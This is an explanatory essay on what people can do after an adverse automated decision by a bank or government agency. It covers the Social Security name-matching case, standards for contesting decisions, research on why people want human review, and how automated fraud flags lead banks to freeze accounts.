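# Asking for a human after an automated decision by a bank or government agency

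## From an automated decision to a request for a person

Banks, lenders and government agencies use software to make many decisions that clerks and officials once made. An *adverse automated decision* is one that hurts the person concerned and that no employee has judged first, such as when software refuses a loan, freezes an account, issues a debt notice or stops a payment. People commonly respond by asking for a human. They may mean *access to a person*, which is the ability to reach an employee, whether or not that employee can change the decision. Or they may mean *human review*, in which a person with the power to change the decision examines it again.

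### One case from data to correction

*Mismatched and Mistaken* (Mancini, Lang and Wu, 2021), a report by two American advocacy organisations, describes a woman in her seventies whom it calls Laura. She lived in senior citizens' housing in Harlem on Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit for elderly and disabled people with almost no other money. In December 2018 the Social Security Administration (SSA) wrote to her that she owed more than $10,000 because she had drawn SSI while ineligible. Staff at her local office told her that she owned real estate in Massachusetts and Washington, DC. She had never lived in either place and knew of no such property. She phoned, and visited the office many times, but staff kept telling her they could do nothing. Meanwhile the agency had cut her payments to recover the debt, and she could barely pay her rent.

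The data came from Accurint for Government, a LexisNexis database that the SSA began using widely in fiscal year 2018 to look for property that recipients had not reported. LexisNexis put a house in a recipient's report if the first and last names matched, without requiring a match on middle initial, date of birth or Social Security number. Anyone who shares a name with a homeowner can therefore become a *false positive*, an innocent person whom the system flags. Comparing birth dates would catch many of these errors before they reached anyone.

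A separate SSA program scored recipients' records and sorted them into high, medium and low "error profiles", and the agency ran the high group through Accurint at periodic reviews. A bad score could only expose Laura to that search. The agency found her ineligible under the resource rule, which allows a single person on SSI no more than $2,000 in countable assets. The recipient's own home does not count, but other real estate does, at its market value minus any loan secured on it. Applying this rule would have been right if Laura had owned two extra properties, but she did not.

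Agency instructions required an employee to go through the Accurint results with the recipient before deciding, and the SSA maintains that it treats a match only as a lead. Mancini and colleagues answer that advocates around the country report otherwise. So on paper a person decided cases like Laura's, and if the advocates are right, the match decided them and a person passed the result on. (The authors are campaigners, and their estimate that thousands of people may have lost benefits wrongly is an extrapolation from government figures. The mechanism is better established than its scale.)

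The notice was another chance to catch the mistake. Laura's letter contained very little information, and suspension letters often failed to identify the property. If a letter gives the address and not just a sum of money, the recipient can at least reply that she has never been there.

Laura then got access to the contact channel but did not get a review. More recently, Ramona Rakestraw, a cancer patient born in Dallas, took her birth certificate to her local office after the SSA questioned her immigration status, according to FOX 4's *Dallas native cancer patient loses SSI benefits*. She still received a letter refusing payment because she was "not lawfully present". It is unclear whether software or an employee first questioned her status. She has appealed, so someone other than the original decision-maker will review her case. Recipients have 60 days to appeal and may go without money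 while they wait, depending on when they file.

Laura eventually found legal help and convinced the agency to reinstate her in full. Local staff can sometimes correct an error at this last stage. In its staff manual, the Social Security Administration (2023) instructs field offices to restore benefits from the original suspension date if a review confirms that the person never got due process. Even after the agency corrects its own record, people may have to take the correction to other organizations that received the error electronically. WSB-TV (2026) advises people whom the SSA has wrongly listed as dead to obtain an "Erroneous Death Case" letter, which they can show to banks, employers and credit agencies.

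### Four things a human might supply

People who ask for a human may hope that person will notice a fact missing from the record. *Social Security Mistakenly Declares Houston Disability Recipient Dead, Halts Benefits* (Dallas Express, 2026) reports that Anthony Morales, a Houston-area man, lost his disability payments when the SSA recorded him as dead, and that he made repeated trips to an office to prove he was alive. Any clerk who sees him at the counter knows he is alive, but that doesn't help him pay his rent if the clerk cannot change the death record.

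Or the caller may want *discretion*, which is permission to depart from the usual rule or the system's output because of the facts of one case. For example, a debt collector's employer might let him give sick people six more months to pay. He has discretion over the timetable, but he cannot cancel the debt, he has no new information about whether it is real, and nobody will blame him if it is not.

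*Authority* is the power to change the outcome. A supervisor who can cancel a debt in the computer system has authority even if her rulebook forbids exceptions, she has never seen the debtor's evidence, and another department handles complaints. A complaints manager is *answerable* for the decision if she signs the apologies and loses her bonus when complaints rise, even if she can't open the debtor's file.

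That last example is contentious. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, quoted in Working Library's *Unaccountability machine*, the former banking regulator Dan Davies proposes a "fundamental law of accountability", which holds that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. On this view, the complaints manager can be blamed for the decision but not accountable for it. Organisations do create such positions. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) warns of a "responsibility vacuum", observing that employees who work with decision-support software often keep final responsibility for the results but in most cases have no say in whether or how to use it.

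### Contestation, recourse and two thresholds

*Recourse*, in its ordinary sense, is any practical way for the affected person to get a decision changed, corrected or compensated. Computer scientists often use the word more narrowly, for a list of changes a person could make to get a different output from the model. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, contrast this technical recourse with legal recourse, which rights a wrong. Through technical recourse, a rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have earned her an interview. Advising Laura to sell her house in Massachusetts would also have been technical recourse. *Contestation* is arguing that the past decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contestation, which starts from the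 possibility that the decision is invalid, from technical recourse, which presumes it is valid.

What does someone need in order to contest? Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. "Revoked" is their shorthand for a family of remedies that includes review, correction and rerunning the procedure. They distinguish two standards of evidence:

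- Under the *triggering standard*, the information shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review.
- Under the *overturn standard*, the information is enough to reverse the original decision.

Their own definition requires only the triggering standard. This seems right, since otherwise people would have to prove a decision wrong before anyone would review it. Laura's denial, together with the fact that the match was on name alone, should have been enough to trigger a review. Reversal might reasonably have required more evidence, such as a property record showing an owner with a different date of birth. An office that demands that record before it will review the decision is applying the standard for reversal too early, and it leaves the investigation to the person least equipped to do it. People also need somewhere to send their information, so Lyons and colleagues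 add that contestability requires a channel for the challenge and a process for reviewing it.

Freiesleben and colleagues work out formally what should suffice to overturn a decision, using lending as one of their examples. Suppose a lender wants to approve exactly those applicants who will repay. Nobody can observe that in advance, so the lender relies on a probability. Let x stand for the applicant's true features, such as salary and debts, and p(x) for the true probability that a person with those features repays. The best available policy is to approve when p(x) is above some threshold t. But the lender doesn't have x or p. It has recorded features x′, which may contain mistakes, and an estimated model q, so it approves when q(x′) is above t. Three kinds of evidence can show that this process went wrong.

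The simplest kind is *incorrect feature values*, where x′ differs from x and entering the true values reverses the result. Laura's case was of this kind, although it involved a fixed rule rather than a statistical model.

*Predictive multiplicity* arises because developers could usually have trained many other models as well justified as the one they chose, and these can disagree about the same applicant. If 70 of 100 such models would refuse her and 30 would approve her, at least 30 are wrong, because only one answer is correct for her features. If the lender's model is effectively a random draw from these models and her data are accurate, the chance that it misjudged her is at least 30%.

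*Overruling evidence* is relevant information that the model did not use. When software flags a student's essay as cheating, the student may have drafts and a version history of it. The flag may be the best guess from the submitted text alone, but it can become indefensible once someone looks at the drafts.

The argument depends on institutions wanting to be correct by their own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial, and Huang and Grote treat this as normal because finding an error may expose the institution to liability. For anyone fighting a bank or a benefits office, it seems safer to assume the dispute is adversarial. Some remedies still take little effort. Huang and Grote imagine a bank that refuses a mortgage applicant because its record of her debts is out of date. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would reveal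 the error, while elaborate explanations of the model might not. For harder cases, they suggest caseworkers who know the system and can help people find the evidence that matters. These caseworkers would have no power over the decision.

### Judging cases in advance

Officials with real power over individual cases used to be common. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called them *street-level bureaucrats* in 1980, meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits and penalties. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how two Dutch agencies eliminated most of theirs.

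Student grants were once close to a personal favour. Officials knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car might conclude that he could pay for his own education. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer produced the decision. A person assessed an application only if the student formally objected. Later, students began entering the data themselves. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a *system-level bureaucracy*, in which no employee handles routine cases and the people who design the system make the important choices.

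Those designers also judge cases in advance, by deciding what a vague term in the law will mean and which databases to connect. An administrative court later rejected the way they had translated the rules on travel expenses in the student grants system. A misreading in the software affects more cases than a street-level official's would, because the software applies it to every student the rule covers.

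Automation kept officials from acting on incidental observations, such as who had arrived by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the support was partial and officials relied on it too heavily, an early example of what researchers call automation bias. But automation also made decisions more rigid. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver convincingly showed that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the camera system that replaced the old procedure, the law no longer allowed this. A driver could still appeal and have an official look at the case, but the official could not reduce the fine for that reason. Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses and a charter guaranteeing that a staff member would assess a citizen's individual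 situation on request.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that by 2014 computers were making 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions, and that they handled about 90% of the country's 11 million annual tax returns. These old rule-based systems did calculations on data from other agencies. Civil servants received the cases that the software set aside, for instance because of a fraud flag or a child born abroad. A family in unusual hardship would not be among them if its data looked ordinary. The agencies expected citizens to spot mistakes on pre-filled forms, but correcting them was not always easy. Some systems could not delete a withdrawn decision and could only attach a note that it was inaccurate.

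### Limits of judgement, authority and incentive

In an interview for Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Davies defines an *accountability sink* as a mechanism that produces a decision with no identifiable human owner. Together with his law of accountability, this gives a practical test: in an accountability sink, nobody the affected person can reach is able to change the decision. The designers of the Dutch fines system could perhaps have changed it, but motorists had no way to reach them.

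Davies set out to write against these arrangements but changed his mind, because a complex economy cannot run on personal decisions alone, and most people want a judge to follow the written law and not her own preferences. He objects instead to the loss of the feedback link between the people a decision affects and those who make it. Laura knew that the match was false, but for months or years she could tell only the staff at the counter, so what she knew could not be used to improve the matching for anybody else.

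When a request for a human fails, or when a human answers and nothing changes, the cause may be a *limit of judgement*, meaning that the system could not tell from the information it had that the data were false or that the case deserved an exception. Such a limit is specific to a system and a date. Name matching in 2018 was poor judgement, but we cannot infer from it what software can do if it can read a deed, compare birth dates and ask the recipient a question.

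A *limit of authority* exists when someone understands the case correctly but is not allowed to act on it, like the Dutch official faced with proof of the missing sign. Better judgement does not help. A very capable AI system at Laura's local office, with the same permissions as the staff who told her there was nothing they could do, would have to tell her the same thing.

There may also be a *limit of incentive*, where the institution could provide a reachable person with power to act but saves money or avoids liability by not doing so. The affected person then bears the *hassle cost*, which is the time, effort and distress of obtaining recourse. The Dutch fines agency at first left its telephone number off the penalty notice because it did not think the public should be able to approach it. LexisNexis attached a disclaimer to Accurint stating that the product was not a "consumer report"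 under American credit reporting law, but Mancini and colleagues argued in 2021 that it was. If they were right, people in Laura's position could have disputed the entry with LexisNexis directly, and the company would have had to investigate it.

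## What people want when they ask for a human

Someone who has been refused a loan or lost a benefit may ask for a human because she thinks a person will spot the mistake. She may also hope to persuade that person, want somebody to listen, or resent being judged by a computer. A survey asking whether people prefer humans would get the same answer for all of these motives, so researchers run experiments that change one part of the process at a time.

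### Choosing how to have a decision reviewed

In 2022 Lyons, Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso published a conjoint study of how borrowers refused by an algorithm would want the refusal reviewed. In a conjoint study, researchers combine features at random to invent options, then have participants repeatedly choose between them. This lets the researchers estimate how much each feature changes the chance that people pick an option.

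In this study, the options differed in who reviewed the refusal, whether the borrower took part, and how long the review took. According to *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), the type and speed of the review mattered more to borrowers than the reviewer's identity. Such rankings depend on the range of options. Speed will look more important in a study that compares a day with six months than in one that compares a day with a week. Still, a bank that answers a request for a human with a months-long file review that doesn't involve the borrower may be providing a human reviewer, the part borrowers care about least.

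In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) propose that people prefer human review because they want control over the process in order to get a better outcome, and they expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued interaction with the reviewer because it let them influence the reviewer and make sure the reviewer understood them. The result about control fits the theory, but it is a correlation, and people who like control may differ in other ways, such as how much they trust computers.

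"Influence" can also mean either persuading somebody of a fact or persuading them to make an exception. Laura, the SSI recipient whom a name match had wrongly identified as a property owner, needed to establish a fact, while a borrower with accurate records and a weak application needs an exception. A sympathetic human might help both of them, but software that compared birth dates would have helped Laura just as well. Participants in 2023 may also have assumed that nobody can argue with an algorithmic reviewer, which is less true of the conversational models available now.

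*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Xia, Tomaino and colleagues, reports two experiments on hypothetical bank loans in which people tended to prefer having a human check the decision before the applicant hears it to having a human look only if the applicant appeals. In the first, 295 people chose between a bank that did one and a bank that did the other. A wish for a better outcome doesn't easily explain this preference, because review only on appeal can lead to more approvals. Suppose an algorithm approves 60 of 100 applicants and a human would reverse one decision in ten, whichever way it went. A check in advance turns six approvals into refusals and four refusals into approvals, which leaves 58 approvals. If only the refused applicants appeal, and all of them do, the human adds four approvals and takes none away, which makes 64.

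In the second experiment, with 974 people, Xia and colleagues told some participants that a human's revision could also go against them. This nudged people towards the appeal. The effect depended on whether a human or an algorithm had made the initial decision, and that interaction accounted for only about 2% of the variation in answers. An appeal takes work and a check in advance does not, so anyone who expects an appeal to be a lot of trouble has a sound reason to want the human first, although the researchers treat that preference as something to correct.

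### Five explanations and what they predict

Several motives could produce a preference for a human, and they lead to different predictions:

- *Error correction*: people want someone who will catch mistakes. They should then value human review more when the system makes more mistakes.
- *Influence over the outcome*: people want to improve their own chances. A human they cannot speak to should then be worth little to them.
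- *Being heard*: people want to put their case to somebody. This should matter to them even when it changes nothing.
- *Dignity*: people object to a machine treating them as a bundle of data. They should object even when the machine is right.
- *Distrust of motives*: people suspect whoever controls the decision of greed or prejudice. They should then prefer the machine if they suspect the official more.

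The first four have roots in research on *procedural justice*, which studies how fair people find the way a decision is made, as opposed to its result. In 1975 Thibaut and Walker tied the value of a fair procedure to the control it gives people over the outcome. In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Lind and Tyler added that people also care about procedure because they take the way an authority treats them as a sign of their standing and of its respect for them.

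Wang and colleagues cite two older experiments that support the idea that being heard has value in itself. Folger found in 1977 that having a voice reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome. Lind, Kanfer and Earley found in 1990 that voice raised judgements of fairness even when it came too late to change the decision. A wish to influence the decision or correct errors cannot explain the 1990 result, because the decision had already been made. People may still be unhappy about losing, but they find it fairer when they have had a chance to speak.

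*Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024) uses six components of fair procedure from the psychologist Gerald Leventhal: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, bias suppression and correctability. Correctability includes being able to ask for incorrect data to be replaced. An institution can do well on one component and badly on another. Software that matches names is consistent because it treats everyone alike, but that didn't help Laura when nobody at her local office would correct the record.

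The dignity explanation draws much of its support from interviews. For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns and colleagues showed 19 people in a small British city fictional cases of algorithmic decisions, three in each of five contexts, and asked them to think aloud. The title illustrates the objection. Interviews like these are good evidence that people have this concern, but they can't measure how much accuracy, money or time people would give up to address it.

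### Algorithm aversion and later findings

Research on these preferences often starts from *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to avoid algorithms even when they perform well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people abandon an algorithm once they see it err. Their participants were deciding whether to rely on an algorithm's forecasts, unlike a person whose loan an algorithm has refused. In 2018 the same researchers found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. This held even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecasts appreciably, which suggests that people wanted some control but cared little about how much.

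Later work found that people disliked algorithms even without seeing them fail. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, compared reactions to identical assessments of whether people would repay loans. Participants considered an assessment less fair if they believed it came from a model. Since the assessments were identical, participants must have been reacting to the label or to their assumptions about who or what had made them.

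Other researchers have found the opposite, sometimes called *algorithm appreciation*. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) reviews several examples. Students in a survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer and less biased than admissions by a committee. Nagtegaal found that public employees thought human decisions fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithmic decisions fairer for simple ones. This may suggest that people object less to a computer adding up their working hours than to one judging whether they were ill enough to miss work.

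Another experiment from that review shows distrust of motives most clearly. Miller and Keiser showed black participants a picture suggesting that black citizens were underrepresented in the local police department. These participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer for traffic control. For someone who expects prejudice, an official's discretion is a danger, even though it also allows the official to accept an excuse, which is an advantage under the influence explanation.

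A much larger survey casts doubt on whether people have a firm preference. In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch asked more than 4,000 people in the United States whether they wanted a human or an algorithm to make a decision about them. Each person read one of four stories, about a coffee shop gift card, a civil traffic fine, a bank loan or a place in a clinical trial. The survey software randomly assigned a human or an algorithm as the default decision-maker, described the relative merits of the two, and let the respondent switch.

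When error rates were unknown and everything else was equal, 65% chose the human. The share was 60% when both decision-makers had low error rates and 64% when both had high ones. If people wanted a human in order to correct errors, that difference should be larger, but this is a weak test because the human and the algorithm made errors equally often.

Respondents were more willing to choose the algorithm when it had a concrete advantage. Its cost or benefit to them mattered even more than its relative accuracy, and speed mattered too. Higher stakes shifted preferences only mildly towards humans, and cost, speed and the default all had larger effects. Access to private information made no significant difference on average. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, Bambauer and Risch suspect that opposite preferences cancelled out. Some people may like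 that code doesn't moralise, while others may want a human who can put a disclosure in context.

These respondents were choosing who should decide in the first place, whereas someone whose benefit has stopped has already had the quick and cheap decision and wants it undone. Bambauer and Risch also left out situations with especially serious consequences, such as criminal sentencing, and losing rent money may be closer to those situations than to losing a gift card. Their finding about defaults still matters, because if people tend to stay with whichever decision-maker they are given, a bank cannot treat a low number of requests for a human as proof that its customers prefer the machine.

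### A human in the background and a right to contest

A bank can involve a person in a decision without giving the customer a way to reach that person. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested this difference with 267 participants and a fictional loan approval process. Descriptions of the process varied in whether they included *human oversight* (a person finds and corrects the algorithm's mistakes), a right to contest the decision, and an explanation of it. The loan was for either a holiday or a home. Participants rated *procedural fairness*, which concerns the process, and *informational fairness*, which concerns what the bank tells the applicant.

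The right to contest raised perceived procedural fairness, and explanations raised perceived informational fairness. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either, and the stakes made no detectable difference. With 267 participants, they could have missed a small effect of oversight. Further analysis suggested that oversight may have lowered some ratings, because participants could see a process involving a human as less consistent and more biased. That worry would have been justified at the old Dutch student grants office, where an official might notice who had arrived by car.

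A right to contest a decision does not guarantee satisfaction. Participants could still rate their own voice and influence poorly when the process included an appeal. Yurrita and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which none of the appeal designs improved perceptions of fairness.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, at a Max Planck Institute in Germany, got a different result for human involvement when they asked about government decisions. They asked each of 1,598 people to rate the fairness of one of four procedures in predictive policing, school admissions and the matching of refugees with municipalities. In one procedure a human decided alone, and in another a machine did. In the other two, a human either used the machine's assessment as additional information or relied on it more often than not.

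Participants rated the machine alone as least fair and the human with additional information as fairest. Perceived accuracy partly explained the high rating of this mixed procedure, which is consistent with people wanting errors corrected. But it did not explain the low rating of the machine alone. People seemed to object to the machine alone for some other reason, plausibly dignity, though the experiment does not establish this.

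The two remaining procedures tied in the middle, with participants rating a human who mostly went along with the machine as fair as a human who did all the work. This should worry anyone who wants human review to be meaningful, because an agency could get much of the credit for having a human by employing one who rarely disagrees with the computer. Fairness ratings don't measure whether reviewers improve decisions.

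A human mattered to these participants and not to Yurrita's, perhaps partly because the Max Planck study varied who decides, from a human to a machine, while Yurrita and colleagues added a supervisor to an algorithm that was already deciding. Wang and colleagues suggest this explanation for the difference between Yurrita's result and their own. The settings also differed, and people may expect more from a government placing refugees than from a bank considering a holiday loan.

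### Whether an appeal is worth more when errors are common

Wang and colleagues designed the most direct test of error correction. They studied hiring, where automated systems often reject applicants before anyone reads their applications. They recruited 1,919 U.S. job seekers through Prolific, an online research panel, and gave each of them eight pairs of hiring systems to choose between. The systems differed in who decided and in whether they wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. They also differed in whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human re-review after rejection, and an independent audit for bias.

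The effects below are changes in the chance that a job seeker picks a system. For example, adding a human re-review raised that chance by 15.6 percentage points.

| Change to the hiring system | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
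| Human re-review after rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Human involvement was worth about as much to these job seekers as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds. If they wanted humans and appeals because of the errors, they should have wanted them more when errors were more common. Suppose an appeal is valuable only because it reverses wrongful rejections, and reviewers catch a constant share of them. Its value should then triple when the error rate rises from 10% to 30%. With an average effect of 15.6 points, that would mean a rise of about 15 points, from roughly 8 at the lowest error rate to 23 at the highest.

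Nothing like that happened. Before looking at the data, Wang and colleagues decided to count a change of up to 5 points in either direction as negligible. They then used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a larger change. Passing this test is stronger evidence than failing to find a significant change, which may only mean that the sample was too small. The data ruled out a change of more than 5 points for the re-review, the option of a human from the start and the audit. For the first two, they also ruled out a change of more than 3 points.

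If people wanted humans involved to correct errors, the advantage of human involvement over AI alone should grow with the error rate, but it appeared to shrink. It was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The apparent decline was statistically significant in one type of model but not in another, so it is not strong evidence that people want humans less when machines fail more.

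Job seekers also paid surprisingly little attention to what the human would do. A human can see every application when AI only makes suggestions, but sees only those that pass when AI screens first. An applicant wrongly rejected at screening is no better off than if the AI had decided alone. Yet respondents preferred the first arrangement by just 3 points, and the gap did not grow with the error rate. They seem to have reacted mainly to the words "human decides".

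These results are strong evidence against a simple version of error correction, but they don't rule out a more complicated one. The descriptions included the option of a re-review but not how often it succeeded, and an applicant might assume that an employer with a bad system has bad reviewers too. A higher error rate would then not make an appeal more valuable to her, even if she cared only about correcting errors. Or she might take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate suggested. An experiment could test this by also varying how many wrongful rejections the reviewers reverse.

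We also can't tell from this experiment which of the other explanations is right. Wang and colleagues note that standing, dignity and distrust of unaccountable systems would all produce the same flat pattern. They also ask whether the pattern would hold where people cannot take their application elsewhere. A rejected job seeker can usually try another employer, but a Social Security applicant has no other agency to try. Someone in Laura's position might care much more about whether the reviewer can find the error.

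### Hypothetical choices and real losses

Almost all of these participants were only imagining a decision. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) came closer to a real loss. The researchers told crowd workers that an algorithm had processed their work history and that they had passed or failed a test for a "Master" qualification. The researchers actually assigned the results at random, so those who failed were no worse at their work than those who passed.

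Yurrita and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of *outcome favourability bias*, in which people find a process fairer when it has favoured them. They also report that it found no evidence that people consider a process with both a human and an algorithm fairer than a fully automated one. If the result affects how fair people find the process, some requests for a human after a refusal are really requests for a different answer, which people who were wrongly flagged are entitled to. The bias also makes it risky to apply the Max Planck ratings to people who have just lost a benefit, because the participants in that study did not know how any particular case had turned out. Older research cited by Wang and colleagues found that fair procedure matters most to people whose outcomes are bad, so hypothetical studies might also understate how much a decent process matters to them.

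People can accept a practice without considering it legitimate. The job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on a five-point scale and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway. These figures reflect what people said they intended to do, not whether they applied. Similarly, a bank should be careful not to assume that customers who keep their accounts approve of its automated decisions.

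Appealing is also much easier in an experiment than after a real loss. In a conjoint study, an appeal is a line on the screen that takes no effort to choose. A real appeal means finding the right form, gathering evidence and waiting, perhaps without money. The experiments may therefore overstate how many people would appeal. But an institution that measures demand by counting appeals will miss everyone who wanted to appeal and gave up.

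## Frozen and closed bank accounts

When a bank freezes an account, the customer can't move the money in it; when it closes an account, it ends the contract and pays out the balance. A freeze is often an automated decision, because software can block a payment within seconds. Banks say they investigate before closing an account, but the customer can rarely talk to whoever investigated.

### From a flag to a closure

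Banks use software to screen for fraud and money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime). Fraud checks have to be quick because a bank may be unable to recover a stolen payment once it has gone. Money laundering checks can cover months of transactions. In both cases, the software raises an alert when activity breaks a fixed rule or receives too high a risk score.

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, so people with something to hide sometimes split a large sum into smaller deposits. A rule that flags these deposits will also flag a bar that takes in $8,000 in cash most weeks. Johnson (2024), writing for the Institute for Justice, a legal advocacy group, reports that a bank closed the account of Bryan Delaney's New York City bar in 2023 because the bar regularly deposited cash in amounts under $10,000. The bank also closed the personal accounts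 of Delaney, his wife and his business partner. The institute's page *Bank Account Closures* lists overseas transactions and purchases at gun shops among the activities that banks may consider suspicious.

An alert normally goes to an analyst in the fraud or compliance department, not to branch or telephone staff. The analyst checks whether the activity makes sense for this customer, may ask for documents, and either dismisses or escalates the alert. The bank may already have frozen the money by then. If the suspicion remains, the bank sends the authorities a *suspicious activity report* (SAR).

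Patrick McKenzie, who used to work at the payments company Stripe, writes in *Seeing like a bank* (2023), an essay in his newsletter Bits about Money, that banks can file suspicious activity reports (SARs) for innocuous reasons and sometimes have to. He says a bank will frequently end the relationship after several reports about the same customer. A customer can therefore lose her account without anyone at the bank concluding that she did anything wrong.

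Some freezes start with a missing document or a police inquiry. Bank of America blocked a Kansas couple's account after they ignored a form demanding proof of citizenship from the husband, who was born in the United States (Morris, 2018, *Bank of America Freezes Family's Accounts After Demanding Proof of Citizenship*). The law firm McDonald Carano (2025) reprinted a news story about Sebastian Filutowski, a Florida man who sold his car for more than $57,000 in cryptocurrency. Investigators traced the payment to a kidnapping and robbery in Las Vegas. Filutowski's account stopped working, and bank employees gave him no help until he was told to contact a Las Vegas detective. Because the suspicion about the money was apparently correct, more accurate tracing would not have spared him, and he needed someone to ask how he got it.

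Customers often find out that their account has been frozen or closed when a card stops working. A customer of PNC, an American bank, found out in 2023 while trying to buy petrol. When she phoned, staff told her that the bank could choose its customers and had chosen not to bank with her. Her complaint appears in *Analysis of CFPB consumer complaints related to debanking* (2025), a memo by the Democratic minority's staff on the Senate Banking Committee. "Debanking" is a common name for closing accounts against the customer's wishes. The memo quotes customers' complaints, which nobody has checked against the banks' records.

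### Why most flagged customers can be innocent

When fraud is rare, even an accurate system can flag mostly innocent people. As an invented example, suppose a bank has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its system catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 999,000. It therefore flags 900 fraudulent accounts and 4,995 legitimate ones, so about 85% of the flagged accounts belong to innocent customers.

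Suppose a reviewer examines all 5,895 flagged accounts and clears 80% of the innocent customers and, by mistake, 10% of the fraudulent ones.

| | Fraudulent | Innocent | Share innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the system | 900 | 4,995 | 85% |
| Cleared by the reviewer | 90 | 3,996 | 98% |
| Still restricted | 810 | 999 | 55% |

The review lifts the restrictions on 3,996 innocent customers, but also on 90 fraudsters, so the bank now stops 81% of the fraudulent accounts instead of 90%. The other 999 innocent customers are still restricted. They may find it harder to get help than before, because if they ask for a human, the bank can say that someone has already reviewed their case.

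If each review costs $25 and each released fraudster then steals $5,000 from the bank, the total cost is about $597,000, or roughly $150 for each innocent customer freed. A bank that expects to lose less than $150 by wrongly freezing an innocent customer's account would save money by skipping the review. The customer might lose far more if her rent is in the account, but the bank won't count her loss unless a court or regulator makes it do so.

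Better software could achieve as much as this reviewer. A system that wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent accounts would flag 999 of them, as many as the reviewer leaves restricted. The bank would also stop all 900 frauds and pay for no reviews. How much a human adds therefore depends on how accurate the software is. But even with the better system, more than half of the flagged customers would be innocent and would still need a way to show it.

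### An investigation by filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid state unemployment benefits on prepaid cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, announced in *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* that the bank had automatically and unlawfully frozen people's accounts with a faulty fraud detection program, and had then given them little recourse when there was no fraud.

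The CFPB (2022) defines this "Fraud Filter" as the automated process the bank used to investigate cardholders' notices of error between September 28, 2020 and June 8, 2021. A cardholder sends such a notice when, for example, she sees a withdrawal she did not make. The investigation consisted of running the filter, so someone who reported a theft could become the suspect.

The bank neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Fines Large National Bank*. If the CFPB was right, the filter worked poorly, and the bank chose to rely on it and to make its mistakes hard to undo. Regulators penalized the bank in July 2022, more than a year after it had stopped using the filter. The CFPB expected redress to reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

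### The employee who answers

Most people with a frozen account phone the bank. McKenzie describes a typical support department as having three tiers. Tier One agents can see an account but can change very little in it. They follow scripts and have a few preset actions, which are enough to keep more than 90% of callers from calling again. Tier Two agents have a few years' experience and may spend the bank's money to settle small problems. (In a customer service job outside banking, McKenzie could spend about $200 without involving his managers.) Tier Three agents are professionals with time to work out what happened across the bank's different systems.

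Banks keep poor records of conversations, although their records of money are excellent. McKenzie writes that in the best organisations, a Tier One agent can pass about a tweet's worth of text to Tier Two. Elsewhere, the caller has to explain the problem again. Some tasks belong to another department. If a cheque from the bank gets lost in the post, a Tier Two agent may only be able to send Operations a request and promise that somebody will call. The agent cannot see whether anybody does, and senior managers may not know either.

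McKenzie did not base this on a survey of banks, but customers describe much the same thing. In early 2024 a Wells Fargo customer in Virginia, whose closed account had held all her money, complained that she had spoken to five people by phone and visited two branches, and nobody could tell her where or when the bank had sent her cheque.

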